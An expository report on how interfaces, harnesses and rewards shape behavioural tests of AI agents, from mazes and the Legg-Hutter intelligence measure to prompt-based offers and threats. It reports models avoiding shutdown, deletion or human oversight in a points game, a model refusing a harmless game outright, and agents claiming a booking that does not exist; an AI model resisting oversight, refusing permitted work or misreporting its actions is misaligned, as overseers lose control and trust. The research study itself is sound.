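# Behavioural evaluation of AI agents: how rewards and interfaces shape what a test measures

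## The parts of a behavioural test

An evaluator uses a behavioural test to infer what an agent can do, or tends to do, from its actions on a task, without inspecting its internals. The agent can be a program, a language model with its tools, a person or an animal. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, define behaviour as patterns of action that arise from the interaction between an agent and its surroundings. By that definition, the result of a test depends on both the agent and the situation in which the evaluator puts it.

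Researchers can also evaluate an AI system by reading its program instead of watching its behaviour. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this white-box evaluation. It works when someone can analyse an algorithm and prove how well it will perform, as in noughts and crosses. Most modern AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for such proofs, so researchers mostly measure their behaviour, as psychologists do with people and animals.

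The methods come from fields that developed separately. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, choose apparatus and rewards with great care. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013), when they work in zoos and aquariums they usually interview the local curators before deciding how to interact with an individual animal and what to reward it with. Psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, contributed batteries of abstract problems and the practice of measuring one ability with different versions of a test, such as a written one for deaf people and an oral one for blind people. AI research contributed competitions and benchmarks, which are shared collections of problems. Most of these began as checks on whether a specialised system did its job. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes them from tests of ability, where success on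 a problem matters as evidence that the system could also handle problems it has never met.

### One maze, three agents

A small maze with one entrance and one exit can be given to a person, a program or a rat. The person sees it as a picture on a screen and presses the arrow keys. The program receives it as a string of characters, with one symbol for walls and another for open floor, and returns letters that stand for moves. The rat walks through a wooden version and finds food at the exit.

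The task is the problem they all face, getting from the entrance to the exit, regardless of how it is presented to the agent. The environment holds the current state of the maze and changes when the agent acts. It could be wooden corridors with the rat inside them, or a few lines of code that track a marker's position. The interface turns that state into something the agent can perceive, and turns the agent's output into actions. A reward is a signal or benefit that depends on what the agent does, and that the agent receives, expects because someone promised it, or learned to obtain in training. The score is the number the evaluator records.

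| | Person | Program | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent perceives | A picture | A string of characters | Walls, floor and smells |
| How it acts | Arrow keys | Letters that stand for moves | Walking |
| Possible reward | Payment, or the satisfaction of finishing | Often nothing during the test; a signal during earlier training | Food |
| Possible score | Solved or not | Solved or not | Solved or not |

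Dowe and Hernández-Orallo base their account of testing on this separation between a task and its interface, since a single task can have an unlimited number of interfaces. They illustrate it with a test that they and colleagues had given to both humans and programs, printing the same exercise as a raw character string and as a graphical display. Converting one into the other takes trivial computation, but they argue that people would do much better with the graphical version. Programs usually take their exercises as data structures. Comparing humans with programs is fair only if neither version adds or hides information about the task.

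### Encode, decode, execute

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) describes the interface of a language-model agent as three operations, and the description also fits the other agents. The interface encodes the state for the agent, decodes the agent's output into an action, and executes that action in the environment. In the maze, the state might be "marker in row 2, column 3". The encoder prints a grid with the marker in that cell. The program outputs "R", the decoder converts this to a move to the right, and execution shifts the marker by one cell unless a wall blocks it.

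Different outputs can mean the same action, which gives the decoder a direct influence on behaviour. Write s for the state, c(s) for its encoded form, y for an output, and d(y) for the action to which that output decodes. The model supplies a probability π(y | c(s)) for every output. The probability that the agent takes action a is then

Π(a | s) = Σ π(y | c(s)), summed over all outputs y for which d(y) = a.

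Suppose the program answers "R" with probability 0.5, "right" with probability 0.3 and "L" with probability 0.2. If the decoder treats "R" and "right" alike, the agent moves right 80% of the time. If it matches only single letters, the agent moves right 50% of the time and wastes 30% of its turns, even though the program is the same.

For similar reasons, *When Agents Fail* (2026) separates four things at every step: the state of the environment, the raw signal from it, the model's output, and the action the system executes. One output can lead to several actions or none. A reply such as "right twice, then down" may produce three moves under one interface and an error message under another. An evaluator who records only the executed moves cannot tell whether the model planned badly or the interface discarded its plan.

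### What a language-model agent contains

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls. It can output a request to use a tool but cannot run the tool, and it stops after answering one prompt. A language-model agent is a model together with a harness, the software that lets the model act repeatedly on an environment. The harness is this kind of agent's interface.

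*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, lists five things a harness fixes at a minimum: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the available actions, how observations are encoded, what stays in the model's context window (the limited text it can process at once), and when to stop. For the maze, the system prompt might explain the symbols and ask for one of four letters. The harness sends the grid, reads the letter, moves the marker and sends the new grid, perhaps dropping the oldest grids to save space. It stops when the marker reaches the exit or after fifty moves.

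In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) proposes a stricter test with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The limit of fifty moves would meet the last condition. In working systems each part is much larger. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists terminal output, screenshots and web page structure among the observations a harness prepares, and function calls, shell commands and browser clicks among the actions it carries out.

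The word "harness" does not yet have a settled meaning. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything outside the model. The broad sense is more useful for testing, because a change anywhere outside the model can change the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which enables the model to act, from the evaluation harness, which is the infrastructure that runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Anthropic adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and its agent harness together.

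### Reward and score

The rat's food is a reward, while the number of wrong turns the experimenter records is a score, which the rat has no access to. The reward and the score can be the same, as when a person earns a dollar for every maze solved and the evaluator records the dollars, and some formal measures of intelligence define them as equal. They can also be entirely separate. A language model typically received its rewards during training, as numbers the training algorithm used to measure whether the model was improving. During a later test, it may receive no reward and have no information about how the evaluator computes the score.

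Hernández-Orallo writes R(π, μ) for the measured performance of a system π on a problem μ. This R is what this report calls a score, not a reward. Because the agent, the problem or the measurement may involve chance, evaluators usually want the expected value E[R(π, μ)], which they estimate from repeated attempts, or trials. For a collection of mazes, they commonly average these values, weighting each maze by its probability of appearing in the test.

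A score also depends on what the evaluator decides to count. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, or a program may report that it has left the maze when its marker is in a dead end. An evaluator can also mark a correct answer as wrong. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated mazes with loops, which allow more than one route to the exit, but counted only exact matches with the reference solution as accurate, so a correct path that differed from it was marked wrong.

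### Ability, tendency and construct validity

An ability is what an agent can do, and a tendency is what it does when it is free to choose. The AI literature often calls them capability and propensity, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) does. If a maze has two equally short routes, one with red walls and one with blue, an agent's choice between them reveals a tendency but nothing about its skill at mazes.

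Capability and tendency are hard to separate in practice because tendencies affect performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports measurements of four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance. A very cautious agent in the maze might double back to check every junction and run out of moves, and the evaluator would record that it failed to navigate.

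Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability or tendency it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that researchers in that field needed it for things no one can verify directly, such as personality.

High scores can be as hard to interpret as low ones. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of mazes presented as pictures. It transcribed each picture into a text grid and then tried possible paths one after another, using thousands of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The score is good evidence that the model can solve picture mazes of that size, but poor evidence of visual planning, if that means finding a route by looking.

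Early animal psychologists faced the same difficulty. In a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris retells George Romanes's nineteenth-century account of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch and pushing with her hind legs. She may have understood the mechanism, imitated people, or found the movements by trial and error. Opening the door once doesn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations lead to different predictions about how she would handle a different latch. Testing her on a door with a different latch is therefore more informative than watching her open the same one again.

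### Three explanations of a low score

An agent may fail most of its mazes because it can't solve them, because it isn't trying, or because it can't read or operate them. A rat may not try if it has just eaten, and a person may click through to collect a fee that doesn't depend on the result. An agent may be unable to read or operate a maze because the picture is too small, the corridor is too narrow, or the decoder expects "R" and the program writes "right". The score can be identical in all these cases. An evaluator can tell them apart by changing one part of the test and holding the others fixed, for instance by offering the rat better food in the same maze or giving the program the same maze in another format.

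*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text, giving each the same boards as pictures and as equivalent text grids. The models could make up to three moves before seeing the updated board. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, solved 46.7% of the mazes from pictures and 84.4% from text. Asked for the row and column of a marked cell, it was right 27.1% of the time from the plain picture and 77.9% of the time when the picture had coordinate labels along the border, about the same as from text. It struggled mostly with counting rows and columns, so the picture score alone would have understated its ability to find a route. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did at least as well from pictures as from text, and both solved more than 99% of the mazes from pictures.

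Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct has the same architecture as the "Thinking" model but was trained differently. It solved 9.3% of the mazes from pictures and 5.8% from text, close to the 7.1% that random moves achieve, and it predicted the result of a single move barely better than guessing in either format. Here inability looks like the better explanation, and Zhang and colleagues classify the model as unable to apply the rules. This diagnosis doesn't always mean that a model can't use the rules at all, though. In a parallel test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, three of the four models with the same diagnosis couldn't apply the rules from a board but applied them correctly 89% to 98% of the time when the researchers told them what the two cells ahead of the player contained.

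Lack of effort is the hardest of these explanations to apply to a language model, since there is no need to suppose that the model was bored or unrewarded. The nearest equivalent is an ability that the model does not use by default. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed almost completely on the five-by-five mazes of Li and colleagues when the prompt just asked for a path, but solved 78% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. The low score therefore reflected the model's default behaviour more than its ability. However, the longer prompt also laid out a procedure for solving mazes, which may explain part of the gain. Since the prompt is part of the harness, one could equally describe the first result as a fault in the interface.

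Faults on the output side are just as easy to mistake for inability. Anthropic describes a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. A competent agent can fail if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the grader checks only one location. Anthropic says that when a leading model scores zero over many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task.

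A low score thus supports a weaker conclusion than a high one. Cherep and colleagues draw this point from animal research, where failure to detect a capacity does not establish that the animal lacks it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that no evaluator can try every interface, so the best score found so far will tend to be an underestimate. They mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People around her thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking.

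## Tests that measure ability by accumulated reward

To compare a person, a program and a rat, an evaluator needs a test that works without verbal instructions. One proposal is to reward each agent for doing well, let it find out what earns the reward, and use its total reward as its score. Researchers have developed this idea into a mathematical definition of intelligence, a design for a practical test, and a prototype that they tried on people and a program.

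### Why reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define intelligence for any machine. Informally, they define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent therefore needs some way to know what the goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent could pursue only that goal. A tester could explain the goal in words, but this fails even with dogs and cats.

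Legg and Hutter communicate goals through rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent always aims to collect as much of this reward as it can. The tester sets the goal by deciding what triggers the reward, so the tester and the agent need no common language.

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, then sees the coins and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, "one" is correct half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time, so a good agent settles on "one". If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

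Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this method mixes two abilities, solving a task and working out what the task is. A rat that fails a rewarded maze may be bad at finding its way, or it may not have connected the food with the exit. The method also assumes that the agent pursues the reward.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's measure combines an agent's results from every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. To keep this total finite, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

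There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

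Suppose that there were only two environments, and that two agents earned these rewards:

| | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler environment | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More complex environment | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. Agent B scores 0.6/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.103. A ranks higher, although a plain average would favour B, 0.75 to 0.5. B leads by 0.8 in the complex environment and A leads by 0.3 in the simple one, but each point in the complex environment counts a quarter as much.

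Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but a marker would call that answer wrong. Their weights are meant to ensure that agents which assume simple patterns do better on average.

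Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward. Its K is high, but every agent gets a perfect score, including one that does nothing.

Legg and Hutter also work out how the measure would rank several agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. An agent that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every future course of events, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would rank. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised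 for the human senses.

### Objections to the measure

No algorithm can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the measure exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which can be useful even if tests only approximate it. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. A statistician can check for only a limited number of regularities, but defining randomness as passing those checks would be worse, since someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, they suggest generating programs at random, running the agent in the resulting environments, and weighting its results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents a test that approximates the measure.

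The weights also depend on the reference machine, the abstract computer on which the programs run. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If a different machine needed 5 bits for the first environment in the table and 3 bits for the second, agent A would score 0.041 and agent B 0.131, which reverses their ranking.

Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing machines can alter K by no more than a constant. They expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they found that it had little effect on the ranking of their simplest agents. But they concede that relative scores can change and that no elegant solution exists. A constant of a few bits makes little difference to an environment that takes thousands of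 bits to describe, but it can change which environments have the shortest programs, and those environments get most of the weight.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the sixteen or so simplest environments would account for about 95% of the total weight. A brilliant agent that was careless with trivial problems would therefore score poorly. Many of the simplest environments would also reveal nothing about the agent, because they send the same observation and reward whatever it does.

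They also object to the cap on total reward, because environments with short descriptions tend to give most of their reward early. In one of their examples, the reward for a correct action halves at every turn. The first action is then worth half of the total possible reward, and an agent that needs ten turns to discover the rule has already missed 99.9% of it, so the score measures early luck more than learning.

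### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test to avoid these problems. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's ability, which should become more accurate the longer the test runs. They intended it for agents of any speed or ability. It samples a limited number of environments and gives rewards throughout instead of dividing up a fixed total.

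They replace K with a quantity that a computer can calculate. This quantity is the length of the program plus the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond to an action over a fixed number of turns. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30. Slow environments thus count as more complex, and the test is less likely to select them.

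They also require each environment to be reward-sensitive, meaning that the agent's choices can always affect its reward. Formally, whatever the agent has done so far, there must be two ways of continuing, of equal length and within a set number of actions, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes an environment that always gives the maximum reward, and any trap in which the agent can no longer change its reward. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its actions beyond the door affect its reward. Draughts fails the requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. The authors suggest changing the scoring to give more points for a defeat in 45 moves than for one in 25.

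The test adapts to the agent as follows:

1. It starts with a complexity level of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. It selects an environment at about the current level that the agent has not yet met, and records the agent's average reward during the time slot.
3. It multiplies the level by 1 + R/2, where R is that average reward, between −1 and 1.
4. It makes the time slot 50% longer and returns to step 2.
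5. When the examiner stops it, it reports the mean of all the average rewards.

An agent that earns 0.6 at level 4 moves up to level 5.2, and one that earns −0.5 moves down to level 3. Because the size of the change depends on the reward, an agent does not benefit from deliberately failing so that it gets easier problems. A perfect reward of 1 would raise its level by 50%, and returning to the earlier level in one step would require a reward of −0.67. Alternating between these two rewards would give an average of about 0.17. If the test lowered the level after any negative reward, however small, the agent could alternate between nearly 1 and just below 0, and average about 0.5 without leaving the easy problems.

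The growing time slots can reveal an agent's natural speed, but they also make the score depend on speed. A person who needs a second for each action would be at a disadvantage to a program that could act within a microsecond. The slots are too short for the person in the first 35 environments, which together take less than three seconds. An hour is enough for 52 complete environments, so the person has time to act in only 17. The other 35 count as zeros, so the person's overall score could not exceed 0.33, even with a perfect performance in those 17.

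Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to affect the score, and they expect its influence to shrink in longer tests. It shrinks slowly because each new environment lasts 50% longer than the one before, so doubling the length of a test adds fewer than two environments. An examiner who knows something about the agent can start with longer time slots. They also describe a second version of the test that counts actions instead of seconds. They recommend giving both versions to an unknown agent, since doing badly on the timed version but well on the other would indicate that the agent is intelligent but slow.

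### Why random behaviour should earn zero

If every reward is positive, any agent that keeps acting accumulates a score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require every environment to be balanced, meaning that a random agent earns zero on average in the long run. Negative rewards can be given without punishment. For example, an ape might get no fruit for a reward near −1, one piece for one near 0, and two pieces for one near 1.

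One class of environment they describe shows what happens without balance. The agent can move around a nine-by-nine grid whose opposite edges connect, or stay in place. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move around the grid in repeating patterns. The agent's reward is 1/(d + 1), where d is its distance from Good, minus the same expression for its distance from Evil.

Suppose first that there is no Evil, and that Good moves one cell to the left along the agent's row every turn. Over each cycle of nine turns, an agent that never moves is at distance 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from Good, and earns 0.40 per turn on average. An agent that follows Good earns 1 per turn, so the agent that never moves gets 40% of the best possible score.

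If Evil is in the same row, four cells away from Good and moving in the same direction, it passes the passive agent as often as Good does. The passive agent's gains and losses then cancel, so it earns 0. The agent that follows Good still earns 0.8 per turn.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are more concerned about an agent that is inept but quick. In another of their examples, a robot faces three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It picks a cell by pressing one of three buttons, and gets two bananas for the white ball, one for the empty cell and none for the black ball. A robot that presses at random gets one banana per press on average, while a robot that always picks the white ball gets two. If the random robot presses 1,000 times while the careful one presses 100 times, the random robot gets an average total of 1,000 bananas and the careful one gets 200. If the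 three outcomes are instead scored as 1, 0 and −1, the random robot's expected total is zero and the careful robot's is 100.

A fixed habit can still earn an undeserved score in a single balanced environment. In this example, the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5 per press without looking at the balls. A robot that always presses the second button, or always the third, averages −0.25, so random pressing averages zero. Using many environments that favour different habits should reduce this effect.

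Averaging the rewards also lets an agent act quickly at random until its average happens to be positive, and then stop. To counter this, the authors propose discounting an agent's record when it stops acting. They multiply the number of completed actions by the fraction of the time slot that had passed at the last action, round down, and average only that many rewards, starting from the first. An agent that makes ten lucky moves in the first six seconds of a minute has only one of them counted. If it keeps waiting past the minute, its score falls to zero.

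### People and Q-learning on the same test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's paper contained no experiments. Those came from the anYnt project, which ran from 2009 to 2011. According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the project aimed for a universal test that would also be practical. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) implemented a version of the test and gave it to people and a program.

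The project's environments generalise the grid with Good and Evil. Each is a network of cells, and the available actions are the connections between them. Randomly generated rules produce the network, so its layout varies. Good and Evil follow the same pattern of behaviour, but Good leaves positive rewards as it moves and Evil leaves negative ones. The agent observes the contents of nearby cells and must learn from its rewards which places and objects are worth approaching.

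The program used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After every action, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate in the row for that situation. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future reward counts. If an entry starts at 0, α is 0.5, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 with no later reward expected, the entry rises to 0.5 after the first attempt and 0.75 after the second. Q-learning programs usually choose the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another. Q-learning resembles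 the method used by the table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue, but it also takes later rewards into account.

The human participants needed a different interface from the program's, so Insa-Cabrera and colleagues devised one for them. A Q-learning program does not need a picture, because it can use an observation just as the label of a row in its table.

The comparison was also a check on the test itself. Insa Cabrera's (2011) master's thesis on the prototype, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, set two conditions for success. The test had to give coherent results for a standard AI algorithm, and any difference between the scores of people and the algorithm had to match the real difference in their intelligence. People can reason, plan and draw on years of experience, while Q-learning has only the values in its table, so a test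 with good construct validity as a measure of general intelligence should have put people far ahead.

People did not clearly outscore the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that their results raised questions, including whether test problems should be drawn from a universal distribution, which favours environments with short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already pointed out that such a distribution has almost no chance of generating an environment that contains other intelligent beings, although much of the complexity that people and animals deal with comes from other living things. They cite a study in which young children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with physical objects, but the children were clearly better at social tasks. A test without social tasks may therefore leave out much of what people do best.

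In another 2011 paper, the team responded by proposing a more realistic source of test environments, which they called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. Insa Cabrera's thesis discusses three directions for further work: better adapting the complexity of the exercises, including social behaviour, and making the results more reliable.

The format may also have helped the program. Small environments with few possible observations suit an agent that stores its experience in a table, because it often returns to the same rows. People had to work out the purpose of the exercises from rewards alone, whereas in daily life they usually learn a new game by asking someone for the rules. They also used an interface that the researchers had designed for the test, and a search over interface configurations could show whether a different display would have raised their scores.

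## Whether a reward motivates the agent being tested

If an agent does not pursue the reward, its total reward is a poor measure of its ability. Animal psychologists have a method for separating inability from lack of motivation that can be adapted to AI agents. The adaptation must account for how a reward affects each kind of agent.

### What a reward does to the agent

Food motivates an animal only while it is hungry, and a treat that attracts one animal may not interest another. The reward must also engage the animal without changing the task it has to solve, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe finding such rewards as routine work in comparative psychology. Strong-smelling cheese at the exit of a maze would engage a rat, but the rat could then follow the smell instead of working out the route.

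A program that learns during the test, such as the Q-learning program that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared with people, pursues reward because its designers built that pursuit into the algorithm, not because it has an appetite, so it cannot lose interest in a reward it has found. It can still do badly if it never comes across the reward.

Other programs stop learning before the test. Their developers use reward to shape their behaviour in training, then freeze them by fixing the numbers that determine that behaviour. Giving a frozen program reward during the test can't affect what it does unless the designers made the reward part of what it observes. If the exit was always in the top right corner during training, the program may keep heading for that corner when the exit is somewhere else.

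Evaluators usually test language models with frozen weights, and the reward is often just a sentence in the prompt. The evaluator writes that the model will earn $1,000 or lose three points, but no payment follows. The sentence can affect the output only as any other text in the prompt can. It might still have an effect, because developers train these models on human writing, in which people often work harder for money, and then train them to do what users ask.

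### Control by systematic variation

If fish make more errors than rats in a learning task, the fish may be worse at learning, or they may have been less hungry. Keeping both without food for 24 hours does not make the comparison fair, because a day without food affects a fish much less than a rat. Nobody knows how long each would have to go without food for the two to be equally hungry.

In the 1960s, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a method for handling this problem, which he called control by systematic variation. The experimenter tests each species at several levels of hunger, or with several sizes of reward, and checks whether the difference between species persists. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to make the animals equally motivated.

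Suppose rats make 5, 3 and 3 errors after 12, 24 and 48 hours without food, and fish make 10, 9 and 9 errors after one, three and six days. No level of hunger in that range brings the fish close to the rats, so hunger is a poor explanation for the difference. If the fish instead make 10, 6 and 3 errors, the original difference may have been entirely due to motivation.

The method rules out only the factors that the experimenter varies, and only over the range tested. Fish that dislike the food offered might fail at every level of hunger. A difference that persists therefore makes inability more likely but does not prove it.

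### Three checks for AI agents

An evaluator can test whether a reward motivates an AI agent by varying the size of the reward. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, adding to each prompt either a refusal to tip or a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect answer. If money motivated a model, a promise of $1,000 should affect its answers more than a promise of $1.

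To test whether reward motivates a program that learns from it, the evaluator has to change one reward relative to the others. If a Q-learning program's table starts at zero, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every estimate by ten. The same action still has the highest estimate, so the program behaves as before even though it is pursuing reward.

Another check is to reverse which action earns the reward. In a maze with two arms where only the left has been rewarded, a Q-learning program might estimate the left arm's value at 1 and the right arm's at 0. The evaluator then moves the reward of 1 to the right arm. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, two more visits to the left lower its estimate to 0.5 and then 0.25. One exploratory visit to the right raises that estimate to 0.5, and the program switches to the right arm. A program with frozen estimates would keep going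 left. The two programs could have had identical scores before the reversal, even though only one was still responding to reward.

The evaluator can also replace the reward with a meaningless token. A rat that has never exchanged a plastic chip for food has no reason to run for one. The equivalent test for a language model would be to offer it forty units of an invented currency. If that raised accuracy as much as an offer of dollars, the money could not explain the improvement. A more likely explanation would be that any promise of a bonus indicates that the user cares about the answer.

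### Offers of money and threats in a prompt

Economists pay people to do dull exercises, such as counting the zeros in a table, to measure how effort responds to pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these exercises to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted each exercise 20 times under each of five prompts. In two prompts the researchers promised $0.50 for every correct answer, in two they stated that there was no payment, and in a control prompt they did not mention payment. In one prompt of each pair, they also told the model that it was a human participant.

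| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each average covers 3,680 answers, and chance could easily produce differences this small. Belotti and colleagues also checked whether the offer had opposite effects in different models, which could cancel out in the averages. For most combinations of model and exercise, the offer changed accuracy by no more than ten percentage points, or two answers out of 20. A model that did better with the offer on one exercise often did worse with it on another.

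Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust and always work at their maximum. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the offer of a reward had little room to improve performance. All five prompts already asked for the greatest possible accuracy, and the researchers set the reasoning effort to "high" wherever a model allowed it. On the addition exercise, the models got every answer right without the offer. The experiment also used only one size of reward.

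*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that wording can lower performance. The researchers tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. Before each task, they gave the model one of ten short messages or no message. One message promised $1,000 for success, others used punishment or guilt, and a futility message said that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. A language model graded the results.

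Messages meant to motivate the models had mixed effects. Messages that presented the task as futile or meaningless reduced answer length and the grades for effort and overall performance, so these models did not always work at their maximum. However, a model told there was no point in trying hard could also have been complying with the user, by taking the message as permission to write a short answer.

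Nahum and colleagues also let the models choose between two tasks and attached a message to one of them. The models strongly avoided a task described as futile, and chose a task more often when the message promised money or threatened punishment. An agent trying to avoid punishment would probably choose the other task, unless it thought the threat also applied to refusing the task. The result is easier to explain if the models treated both the promise and the threat as signs that the user wanted that task done.

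### Points against pain and pleasure

Some animals will put up with more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. Researchers who study animal feelings treat such trade-offs as evidence, though inconclusive, that the animal experiences something pleasant or unpleasant. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned the idea into a game for language models. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that number of points. The prompt gives it the goal of maximising points but also states that picking 3 will cause momentary pain. The pain is stipulated, meaning it exists only as a statement in the prompt.

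The researchers varied the pain from 1 to 10 in one version and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another. They ran each level 50 times on each of nine models. In a control without pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

To analyse the choices, they fitted a curve in which the probability of picking 3 at pain level x is

P(3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)).

A negative β₁ means that the model is less likely to pick 3 as the pain gets stronger. At the switch point, −β₀/β₁, it picks 3 half the time. For GPT-4o on the numerical scale, β₁ was −1.61, so each extra level of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by about 0.2. If β₀ were 8.05, the switch point would be level 5, and the model would pick 3 about 83% of the time at level 4 and 17% at level 6.

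GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ all switched in this way on the numerical scale, mostly taking the points when the pain was low and giving them up when it was high. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. In another version of the game, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the points regardless of the pleasure, while GPT-4o gave up points when the pleasure was strong enough.

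Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why some models always avoided pain, and that training to be helpful may explain why some kept to the user's goal when offered pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. Some models also seemed to misread the verbal scale. Command R+, for example, gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them when the pain was "excruciating".

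In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a later version of the game. They replaced pain with consequences that could apply to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. They replaced pleasure with free time. They tested eight models on each of the six consequences, at eleven levels of intensity, giving 48 combinations of model and consequence. In 23 combinations the choice depended significantly on the intensity, but only five showed a coherent preference according to the abstract, or four according to the 8.3% given in the introduction. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

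The researchers also tested whether models avoided shutdown only because they would lose the chance to score points later. They told models either that the game was ending or that more rounds would follow. The chance to score later did not fully explain the models' choices.

### Rooms, letters and coins

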